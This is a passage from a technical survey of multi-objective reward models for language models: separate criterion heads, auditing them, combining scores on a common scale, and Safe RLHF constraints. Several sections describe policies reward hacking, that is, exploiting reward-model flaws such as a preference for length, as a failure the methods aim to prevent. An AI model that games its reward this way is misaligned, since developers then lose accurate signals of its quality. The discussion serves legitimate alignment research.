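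Labels made from free comments are incomplete because people comment on what they notice. A reviewer may mention clarity only when an answer is unclear. The data would then contain few answers labeled as clear, and the developer could not assume that an answer fulfilled the principles its reviewer didn't mention.

A rubric is also less useful for separate rewards if the developer adds all its items into one total before training. Suppose a rubric has three items on accuracy and three on safety. An answer that passes only the accuracy items and an answer that passes only the safety items both get 3 out of 6, so training on the total cannot distinguish them. Keeping a subtotal for each criterion preserves the difference, with scores of (3,0) and (0,3). The total also implicitly weights each criterion by its number of items, so a rubric with six items on accuracy and two on safety gives accuracy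 three times the influence unless the developer corrects for it.

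## Separate reward heads on one shared model

Once judges have labeled the data on each criterion, a developer can give every criterion its own reward head on one shared network. The labels give each head its own target. Heads trained only on overall comparisons lack such targets, so they divide the overall score among themselves arbitrarily. Even with these labels, though, the heads compute their scores from the same features, and a model whose heads largely measure the same thing can do very well on the usual benchmarks.

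### From text to several scores

The network reads the prompt and the response together. At the last token, its final layer outputs a list of numbers, the features $h(x,y)$. Each head multiplies these features by its own weights and adds up the results:

$$s_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot h(x,y) + b_k$$

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 4,096 features, so 19 heads add only about 78,000 numbers to it.

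A developer who has a rating $r_k$ for each response can train head $k$ by regression. A developer who has comparisons on criterion $k$ can use the Bradley-Terry loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \big(s_k(x,y) - r_k\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_k(x,y_w) - s_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose responses A and B have safety ratings of 1 and 3, but the safety head gives them 4 and 6. The comparison loss is 0.13, the same as for the correct scores, because it depends only on the gap between them. The squared-error loss on the ratings is 18, because each score is 3 too high. The head can therefore learn what level counts as safe from regression on the ratings, but not from comparisons.

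On the other hand, regression passes on the differences between lenient and strict raters, which cancel out when one rater compares both responses.

For regression on fixed features, we can work out how far two heads will differ. With $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ and the constants left aside, the best weights for head $k$ are $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[h\,r_k]$. If both heads learn from the same responses, then

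$$w_1 - w_2 = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h\,(r_1 - r_2)\big]$$

The heads differ only to the extent that the shared features predict the difference between the two ratings. When raters score both criteria nearly the same, as they did for helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, the heads learn to give nearly the same scores.

### ArmoRM and its gating network

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, an early and widely used model of this kind. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from a Llama 3 reward model that another team had trained on overall comparisons, removed its single head, froze the rest and fitted 19 new heads by regression. Because the frozen model's features never changed, they could save them once and fit the heads on a CPU.

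The ratings came from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a set of rated computer code supplied five criteria each. Four other datasets supplied one each, including a yes-or-no safety label, and the eighth added examples to one of UltraFeedback's criteria. The team rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1.

No response had all 19 ratings, so each head learned only from the responses that had its label. The head for code readability, for example, learned only from code, but it also scores poems. The team kept similar criteria from different datasets separate because people rated the HelpSteer responses, while GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses, and the two sets of instructions differed. ArmoRM therefore has two "helpfulness" heads, each reflecting how one dataset's raters used the word.

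To combine the scores, ArmoRM uses a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt's features and outputs 19 weights. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. Suppose response A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.2 on safety, while B scores 0.6 and 0.9. On a math problem, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give A a combined score of 0.83 and B 0.63. On a question about explosives, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give A 0.34 and B 0.84.

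The gating network learned its weights from about a million overall comparisons, with the heads and features frozen. ArmoRM therefore uses ratings to train the heads and overall comparisons to determine how much each head counts for a given prompt.

Most of the heads gave higher scores to longer responses. Since the gating weights cannot be negative, no weighting could cancel this tendency. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from every other score, choosing the multiple so that the result had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correction depends on that dataset and uses the verbosity head's estimate instead of a word count.

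Subtracting the part of each head's score that verbosity predicts leaves most other overlap between the heads in place. If two heads correlate at 0.9 with each other and each correlates at 0.6 with verbosity, the subtraction lowers their correlation only to 0.84.

### Why a good combined score says little about the heads

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features, which is the same size, scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of the gain over the Bradley-Terry model came from difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly.

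All these figures are for the combined score. Neither the gating network nor the benchmark uses the names of the heads, so swapping the labels "honesty" and "code readability" would not change any result. The gating network learns whatever weights predict the overall choice, and it can find good ones even if the honesty head measures confidence of tone. Luo and colleagues' random heads, which had no meaning, also became much better predictors once their weights were fitted to a few labeled comparisons.

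The RewardBench result does show that the heads together contain useful information. To show that the honesty head measures honesty, a developer would have to test it alone on pairs where the more honest response is worse overall, because a head that had learned only overall quality would fail that test.

### Auditing a head

An auditor can test a head by changing a single property of a response and seeing which scores move. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) adapts this test to account for unintended changes made during editing. Simply comparing the average scores of positive and negative reviews can mislead. In the paper's example, the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, so positive reviews may score higher on average even when the reward model ignores sentiment. Having a language model rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment doesn't reliably fix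 this, because the rewriter often corrects the typos as well.

Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. Suppose an answer with a false date gets 2.0 from the accuracy head. A first rewrite corrects the date but also polishes the prose, and gets 3.1. A second rewrite puts the false date back, keeps the polished prose, and gets 2.4. The first rewrite scores 1.1 higher than the original, but part of that difference is due to the polish. The two rewrites differ only in the date, so the 0.7 difference between their scores is the effect of the date alone.

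Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit, and if they add to the reward independently of the property under study. The first condition would fail if the rewriter lengthened answers to make them more helpful and shortened them to make them less helpful.

Reber and colleagues rewrote responses from Anthropic's data twice for sentiment, and ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution, which confirms that rewriting has side effects. This test appears to have used ArmoRM's combined score. A developer could audit the individual heads the same way by scoring every kind of edit with every head.

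A second approach is to examine the network's components. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a single-head model of similar size. Because a reward is the sum of contributions from the network's layers, Nadaf could list the ten components in each model that contributed most on test pairs about each of four topics, which were helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The lists for any two topics shared nine or ten components in Skywork-Reward and six to eight in ArmoRM.

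This suggests that ArmoRM processes different topics somewhat differently, but the analysis does not compare its heads. By default, the library measures contributions to the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, without the gating network. A large contribution is also weak evidence that the model depends on a component. When Nadaf replaced components one at a time in one example per topic, the size of a component's contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it.

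Nadaf also reports cosines between ArmoRM's directions for the four topics, which range from 0.34 to 0.95. These directions seem to come from the network's activity on contrasting examples, not from the heads' weights. The library can compare the 19 heads directly, which would be closer to an audit, though two heads with different weights may still give very similar scores.

### ODIN and a criterion that needs no judge

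Training the heads in ArmoRM required hundreds of thousands of ratings. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separated two scores using only overall comparisons and token counts. The goal was to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, in this case by writing longer answers that are no better.

ODIN has a quality head $s_Q$ and a length head $s_L$. Write $\Delta s_Q$ and $\Delta s_L$ for the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, $\ell$ for length in tokens and $\rho$ for correlation. With all the terms weighted equally, as in the main experiments, the loss is essentially

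$$-\log\sigma(\Delta s_Q + \Delta s_L) \;+\; |\rho(s_Q,\ell)| - \rho(s_L,\ell) \;+\; |w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

The first term is the usual loss on the sum of the two heads. By itself, it would allow any split of the total between them. The next two terms push the length head's output to vary with length and the quality head's output not to, and the last pushes the two heads' weights toward a right angle. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses the quality head to train the policy.

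ODIN works with pairwise data because length can be measured directly by counting tokens. The count gives the length head a target, and the quality head learns the rest of the preference. Chen, Zhu and colleagues state that, in general, a developer needs outside supervision for all but one of the rewards. To separate accuracy, clarity and safety, a developer would need separate measurements of two of them. ODIN measures only length, so its quality head still mixes all three.

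They trained it on about 22,000 comparisons, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The next table splits accuracy by which response was longer.

| Reward model | Preferred response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 86.8% | 39.3% |
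| ODIN's quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The preferred response was longer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the single head picked the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN's quality head about 73%. So the quality head still picked the longer response more often than the human judges did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length.

This may be because the loss computes the correlation across all the preferred responses in a batch, and then across all the rejected ones, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 10 and 20 tokens, another has answers of 110 and 120, and a head gives 1 to the shorter answer and 2 to the longer one in both pairs. The head always ranks the longer answer higher, yet its scores have a correlation of only 0.10 with length across the four answers. A penalty on the length difference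 within each pair would address the problem more directly.

On 60 prompts, eight students preferred answers from models trained with ODIN to answers of similar average length from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Removing part of the preference for length was apparently enough to improve the trained policies. It can also remove useful information, since some answers are longer because they are more complete.

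### Different weights, similar scores

ODIN's last term makes the two heads' weights perpendicular, but this does not make their scores uncorrelated. With $C$ for the covariance matrix of the features across responses, the covariance of two scores is

$$\text{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = w_1^\top C\, w_2$$

The correlation between two heads' scores depends on how the features vary as well as on the weights. Suppose there are three uncorrelated features. The first tracks overall quality and has a variance of 25, while the other two each have a variance of 1. Let the accuracy head have weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the clarity head (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each score then has a variance of 9.64 and their covariance is 9, so their correlation is 0.93, even though the cosine between the weight vectors is only 0.36. Nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first feature.

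Features like these are likely when the network has already learned to predict overall preferences, as ArmoRM's had. That training rewards separating good responses from bad ones, but not preserving distinctions that don't affect the overall score. If two responses have identical features, each head must give both the same score, whatever labels it learned from. Much of the information may survive, however, because the underlying language model has learned a great deal about text. If a distinction survives in a feature with little variance, regression can still find it with enough accurate labels.

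The heads can also affect each other when the shared network keeps training. Suppose a response's accuracy score is too low by 1. Training raises it by moving the features along the accuracy head's weights. If we treat the features as free to move and take a step of 0.1, the accuracy score rises by 0.1. The clarity score also rises by 0.036, although no one has judged clarity, because the dot product of the two heads' weights is 0.36. Perpendicular weights would prevent this, but not the correlation that comes from the features themselves.

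Heads extracted from overall comparisons also overlap. When Luo and colleagues fitted weights over their heads for each criterion, the storytelling weights had a correlation of about 0.87 with both the humor weights and the linguistic creativity weights. Some of this overlap may be real, since humor often makes a story better.

### SMORM and joint training

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMORM, which trains one head on overall comparisons and several others on ratings. Both kinds of data update the shared network. SMORM combines them because overall comparisons are plentiful but reward models trained on them alone are easy to exploit, and good ratings are scarce.

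Write $w_0$ for the weights of the overall head and $w_1, \dots, w_K$ for those of the criterion heads. The joint loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(w_0\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)\Big) \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w_k\cdot h(x',y') - r_k\big)^2$$

The first part uses the comparisons and the second uses the ratings. The comparisons and ratings can cover different prompts and responses. After training, a developer can use the overall head, the average of the criterion heads, or the average of both.

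The main robustness test used comparisons from Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 preference examples, and ratings from HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rated examples that also appeared in Skywork80K, so the improvement could not come from additional responses. They then used the reward model on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. The base model was Gemma 2B. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, was the "gold" standard of quality.

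They tested two ways of using a reward. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ from 1 to 405 gives the policy more chances to produce a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The second was training the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. If the reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

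| Reward model | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, which also trains on generating text | Falls | Rises |
| ODIN | Rises modestly | Falls |
| Separate overall and criterion models, averaged | Rises, but below the ordinary reward model | Rises steadily |
| SMORM, overall head | Among the highest | Among the highest |
| SMORM, average of all heads | Among the highest | Among the highest |

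The overall head did about as well alone as with the criterion heads, so its advantage must come from the shared features, which training on the ratings had changed. With a larger base model, Mistral 7B, the ordinary reward model and GRM showed no clear sign of exploitation, though SMORM still scored higher. These results are good evidence that ratings can make an overall reward more robust. But the gold standard is a single score, so the test does not measure whether the heads are separate.

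### The 7B model and the 70B model

Zhang and colleagues say in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, that their method enables a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter one. They base this on a RewardBench average of 89.0 for a SMORM model, against 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings. The 0.2-point difference is smaller than the sampling error, so it is safer to call the two models equal.

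The smaller model matched one ten times larger, but it also had more data, since it learned from 40,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons as well as the ratings. It used a gating network trained on the same comparisons to combine its criterion scores. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on Skywork80K and HelpSteer2 scored 90.4, matching ArmoRM on this average with far fewer ratings.

The effect of joint training is clearer when the base model stays the same. With Mistral 7B and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the plain average of the criterion heads scored 66.0 on RewardBench when the heads were trained on ratings alone and 79.9 when the network was also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

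In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the comparisons by adding up the existing HelpSteer2 ratings, which added no new judgments. The average of the heads still improved from 51.3 to 56.8, although guessing would score about 50. Joint training thus helps the criterion heads predict overall quality, partly through the loss itself and partly through the additional comparisons.

### What the theorem bounds

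Zhang and colleagues explain the results with a theorem that links the overall score $s_0$ to the average of the criterion scores. For constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,s_0(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the sum of the criterion scores correlates positively with overall preference. The last assumption is reasonable for the usual criteria, since people tend to choose responses that are better in most respects. But it can hold even when one criterion correlates negatively with preference. If the covariances with preference are 0.8 for accuracy, 0.7 for clarity and −0.5 for safety, their sum is positive, even though the responses people prefer tend to be less safe.

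The conclusion has the same limit. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, a response with an overall score of 6 must average at least 2 on the criteria. Scores of (2, 2, 2) and (6, 5, −5) both satisfy this, so a policy trained on the overall head could produce a response with the second set of scores without violating the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the response with the higher overall score has the higher average. A response with an overall score of 4 must average at least 1 but could average 5.

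The size of $\varepsilon$ also matters, because any bounded score satisfies the inequality if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. In the proof, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the size of the parts of the criterion heads that do not align with the overall head. If every criterion head were a multiple of the overall head, $\varepsilon$ would be zero. So the guarantee is strongest when the heads measure the same thing and weakens as they become more distinct. It supports using SMORM for a robust total score, but gives no reason to expect the criterion scores to be independent.

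(The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss and assumes that the best weights keep their direction. This is true only for some distributions of features.)

According to a second theorem, joint training with enough data lowers the error of both kinds of head, because every additional label carries information about the shared network. The theorem assumes that a single setting of the network can fit all the labels without bias. It also measures error against the same kind of labels used in training, so a head could reduce its error by reproducing the raters' halo effect more accurately.

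### What SMORM's heads respond to

The most direct evidence about SMORM's individual heads comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. In its normal pairs, both responses have the same style but differ in key information. The better response is the more detailed one in the easy pairs and the more concise one in the hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues report the better response's average score minus the worse one's, in normalized units. The table compares heads trained only on ratings with jointly trained heads.

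| Head | Easy, ratings only | Easy, joint | Normal, ratings only | Normal, joint | Hard, ratings only | Hard, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

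Joint training clearly separated content from style. The helpfulness and correctness heads now score the better response higher in all three kinds of pair, and the two style heads give nearly equal scores when both responses have the same style. The verbosity head previously made almost no distinction between detailed and concise answers, but now it consistently scores the concise ones higher. Either the team reversed the sign of the score before reporting it, or the head learned to reward concision.

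The three content heads are much harder to tell apart. On the normal pairs, the helpfulness and correctness heads each score the two responses 0.43 apart. The coherence head scored detailed answers higher before joint training, and now scores the better response higher. A wrong fact can make an answer less coherent, but the effect should be small when the writing is otherwise alike. Training on the overall comparisons may have shifted the coherence head toward measuring general quality.

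Zhang and colleagues also used SMORM's criterion heads to track policies during training. When a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, its complexity and verbosity scores rose while the other three fell. The scores can therefore move in different directions, and a developer could use them to notice this kind of reward hacking. When a policy trained on SMORM's overall head, all five scores rose. The policy may have improved in every respect, but the scores are not an independent check because they came from the same model that provided its training reward.

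### Separate models instead of separate heads

Instead of sharing one model across criteria, a developer can train a complete reward model for each, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety. But nineteen models the size of ArmoRM would have about 152 billion parameters in total, and scoring each response would take 19 passes instead of one. Training would also take more computation. Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on high-end graphics processors to train on 40,000 examples.

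Separate models also need more data, because each has to learn useful features from the labels for its own criterion, and good ratings are scarce. In the best-of-n test, Zhang and colleagues found that a weak criterion model lowered the average when they combined it with a separate overall model. The same ratings were more useful when they trained one network on both the ratings and the comparisons.

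One benefit of separate models is that training on clarity cannot change the accuracy score. They can also score different lengths of text, as Wu and colleagues' models did. But using separate models does not remove a halo effect from the labels.

ArmoRM freezes the shared network, so each head learns from its own labels without changing the features that the other heads use, and adding another criterion takes almost no extra computation. But the heads can use only the distinctions that the frozen features already contain.

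## Putting separate scores on a common scale

Suppose a developer has an accuracy head and a clarity head, and each one measures its own criterion. To train a single policy on both, the developer still has to decide how much clarity is worth a given amount of accuracy. Scores learned from comparisons don't settle this, because each score has an arbitrary zero and a unit that depends on how consistently the judges answered.

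### Where the unit comes from

Suppose judges pick the better response 90% of the time when it is one point clearer, but only 60% of the time when it is one point more accurate, perhaps because facts are hard to check. The Bradley-Terry model converts these win rates into gaps of

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

An equally weighted sum then counts a point of clarity 5.4 times as much as a point of accuracy. A response that is one point clearer and five points less accurate gains 2.20 for clarity and loses 2.03 for accuracy, so training favors it. Clarity gets this extra weight because its labels were more consistent, even though nobody decided that it matters more.

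*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model in which the win rate is $\sigma(\mu/s)$, where $\mu$ is the true gap and $s$ measures the noise in the judgments. Comparisons determine only the ratio $\mu/s$. A 90% win rate could come from a small gap and little noise, or from a gap and noise that are both ten times larger, and more comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two. If the judges never disagree, the learned gap keeps growing until training stops, so the scale of the scores also depends on the length of training.

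The arbitrary zeros matter for rules other than a weighted sum. Suppose response A scores 3 on accuracy and 1 on safety, response B scores 2 on both, and the developer picks the response whose lowest score is higher. B wins, 2 to 1. Adding 5 to both safety scores changes none of the predicted comparisons, but now A wins, 3 to 2.

### Why order is not enough

Better comparisons would not solve the problem if they still recorded only order. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on the other two, so B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better.

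Whitfill and Slocum consider data that record, without errors, which of two responses to a prompt a developer prefers. They prove that no algorithm using only such data can find the best available model for every possible preference over models and every set of available models. They assume that the developer's preference ranks any two models, contains no cycles, and satisfies two standard axioms from economics, continuity and independence. These assumptions imply that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the expected reward of its responses.

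The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt, and the second is better on the other. Two developers agree about this but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must give both the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

The proof also works with criteria in place of prompts. Two developers can agree that one response is more accurate and the other clearer, and still want different responses. So even perfect comparisons on each criterion don't determine the trade-off between criteria.

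The difficulty disappears if some available model gives the best response to every prompt, because ranking the responses is enough to identify that model. In practice, training seems to involve trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that loss had risen on 27% of them by the end, although the overall loss fell.

### How much a developer can lose

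Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how far such an algorithm can end up from the best model. They treat a language model as a fixed set of "circuits", each of which can answer any prompt, and a router that chooses among them. Training changes only the router, which cannot distinguish between some prompts. They assume the algorithm can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training.

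They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there is some set of utilities for which the best reachable model is better by a factor of at least a constant times $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of circuits. The result requires many more prompts than circuits, but holds even if the utilities for each prompt add up to 1.

Their introductory example has a router that must send all prompts to the same circuit. With numbers filled in, it looks like this.

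| Circuit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Ordinary reward model training ranks options by Borda count, which puts A first with 4 points, C second with 3 and B last with 2. C has the highest total utility, but it never comes first on any prompt. If C's utilities were 0.1 instead of 0.9, its total would be only 0.3 and A would be the right choice. The order on each prompt would still be the same, so no algorithm can distinguish these cases from order alone.

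The three columns could also be accuracy, clarity and safety. C would then be a good all-round response, and A would be accurate and clear but dangerous. However, when there are only a few criteria, the loss does not keep growing with the number of responses. If no utility is negative, a developer who picks one of three criteria at random and takes the response with the highest utility on it gets, on average, at least a third of the best possible total.

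Zhao and colleagues think reasoning models provide a real example of a circuit like C. Backtracking, in which a model rechecks and corrects its own steps, helps on hard problems and wastes time on easy ones. They took 50 questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, but it doesn't reflect how much backtracking helps when the direct approach fails.

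### Whether disagreement reveals size

Both theorems assume error-free comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap in utility from how often judges err. If judges err exactly as the model assumes, the size of the gap can be recovered from win rates. Zhao and colleagues accept this, but point out that a developer would have to know the exact relation between errors and utilities.

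A second theorem covers judges who prefer the first response with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of the two responses. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 on one prompt and 0.09 and 0.03 on another both produce a 75% win rate, although the first prompt matters ten times as much. For these judges, the possible loss grows in proportion to $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$.

Whitfill and Slocum object that agreement can be a poor measure of importance. Judges would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry training would give the two improvements about the same value.

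### Asking how much better

Cardinal feedback gives both the direction and the size of a difference. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a number of cardinal queries proportional to $\log^2 m$ is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. For $m = 1{,}000$ circuits, $\log^2 m$ is about 48, while there are 499,500 pairs to compare. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, and the original result counts queries per voter. Prompts take the place of voters here, so the total still grows with the number of prompts. The queries could ask an annotator to flag very poor responses or to say how strong a preference is.

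Whitfill and Slocum collected data of this kind by asking people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other. Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The labelers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing a response. In one pair with a high amount, the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while in a pair with a low amount, both responses answered the question.

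Some labelers state larger amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), then trains the policy so that its implicit score gap $m$ matches the stated amount $w$, using the loss $(m - w)^2$.

In the first test, two artificial models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the second test, an existing reward model supplied exact reward gaps for CDPO but only the signs of those gaps for DPO. CDPO's average reward was about 50% higher. The third test used the amounts from human labelers to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

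| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response favored | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO but did better on the important ones and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The improvements on real data are modest. The first test is the most direct evidence that the amounts help a model choose as people would.

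Whitfill and Slocum's evidence against the Bradley-Terry model itself is weaker. They observe that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution across pairs, but the model's assumption concerns the noise in judgments of a given pair, not how gaps vary between pairs. They also report that CDPO's error in predicting held-out amounts was 56% lower than DPO's. But CDPO trains on amounts, while DPO's scores are in log-odds, so the different units may explain part of the reduction.

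The labelers put a price on the whole improvement, so these data give a better total score but don't provide separate ones. A developer could ask for separate prices for the gains in accuracy and clarity, which would put both scores on the same scale. Halo effects could still bias the answers.

### Normalizing and transforming scores

An easier fix is to divide each score by its standard deviation over a set of responses. If accuracy and clarity both have a true standard deviation of one point, the learned scores have standard deviations of 0.41 for accuracy and 2.20 for clarity. After division, a one-point true difference counts equally on both criteria.

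If responses hardly differ in clarity, however, the same repair creates a new imbalance. If the true standard deviation for clarity is 0.2 points, the learned standard deviation is 0.44, and dividing by it makes a point of clarity worth five points of accuracy. Normalization gives typical differences equal weight, whether or not they matter equally. The developer also has to measure the spread among responses to the same prompt, because the arbitrary constants would distort a spread measured across prompts.

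*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) instead changes the shape of each score. It subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which sets a zero, and then applies the log-sigmoid function:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the transformed score is the log of the probability that a judge prefers the response to the reference. It rises more and more slowly as the response improves on the reference. Suppose one response scores 4 above the reference on accuracy and 2 below it on safety, while another scores 0.5 above on both. The first response has the higher plain sum (2 versus 1), but the second has the higher transformed sum (−0.95 versus −2.15) because great accuracy no longer makes up for poor safety.

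The transformation does not give the scores a common unit. In the example with 90% and 60% agreement, falling one point below the reference lowers the score by 1.61 on clarity and 0.22 on accuracy, a ratio of about seven to one. The scores also depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is unsafe, an unsafe response can score well above zero.

### A zero from safe and unsafe labels

*Safe RLHF* gives the zero a meaning by collecting absolute labels along with comparisons. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harm, where higher means more harmful. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss for the cost model. With $y_h$ for the more harmful response, $y_s$ for the safer one, and a label $\ell$ that is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, the loss on a pair is

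$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_h) - c(y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\ell_h\, c(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\ell_s\, c(y_s)\big)$$

The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. Suppose a judge labels $y_h$ unsafe and $y_s$ safe. The comparison loss is 0.13 whether their costs are 4 and 2 or 1 and −1. But the other two terms add 2.14 for costs of 4 and 2 and 0.63 for costs of 1 and −1, so training moves toward 1 and −1. A response then counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

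If a score has a meaningful zero, the developer can set a limit on it instead of a weight, much as MOPO does with minimum win rates. Safe RLHF maximizes expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold $d$. During training, it maximizes $r - \lambda(c - d)$ and, like MOPO, adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ to keep to the limit. For example, if the threshold is zero, one response might have reward 3 and cost 1, and another reward 1 and cost −1. The first scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.5 (2.5 to 1.5), but the second scores higher when $\lambda$ is 2 (3 to 1).

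This also removes the need for a common unit. If every cost were ten times larger, an average cost below zero would still be below zero, and $\lambda$ would settle at a tenth of its former value.

Like MOPO's floor, the limit applies only to an average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten it. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs rather than only their average.

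*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that cost scores clearly separated safe responses from unsafe ones, and that costs fell after Safe RLHF training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The same cost model measured that drop, so the second finding is not an independent check. The approach should suit any criterion with a clear minimum standard, such as whether an answer contains a factual error, but it is harder to say when an answer is creative enough.

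### Seven ways to combine twelve scores

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven rules for combining separate scores into one reward. His method, MORLAIF, scores responses on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. For each one, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the better of two responses on that principle alone, and Williams trained a separate preference model on its choices. The table shows whether changing the unit or zero point of a single score can change how each rule ranks responses to a prompt.

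| Rule | Affected by unit | Affected by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | No |
| Lowest score | Yes | Yes |
| Soft version of the lowest score | Yes | Yes |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement between scores | Yes | Yes |
| Lower-third quantile | Yes | Yes |
| Median | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean | No | Yes |

Williams trained GPT-2-medium with each rule and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results. All of the resulting models did much better than one trained on a single preference model, and he found the differences between them "indistinguishable from noise", although the rules are very different. Human judges also preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with the weighted sum to one trained on a single preference model. In GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons, the advantage over a single preference model shrank as the models grew.

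Scale may still matter despite this result. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and if one response is better on nearly all of them, it will win under most rules. The rules differ most on responses that are excellent in one respect and terrible in another, and an overall win rate is unlikely to show how a policy handles those.

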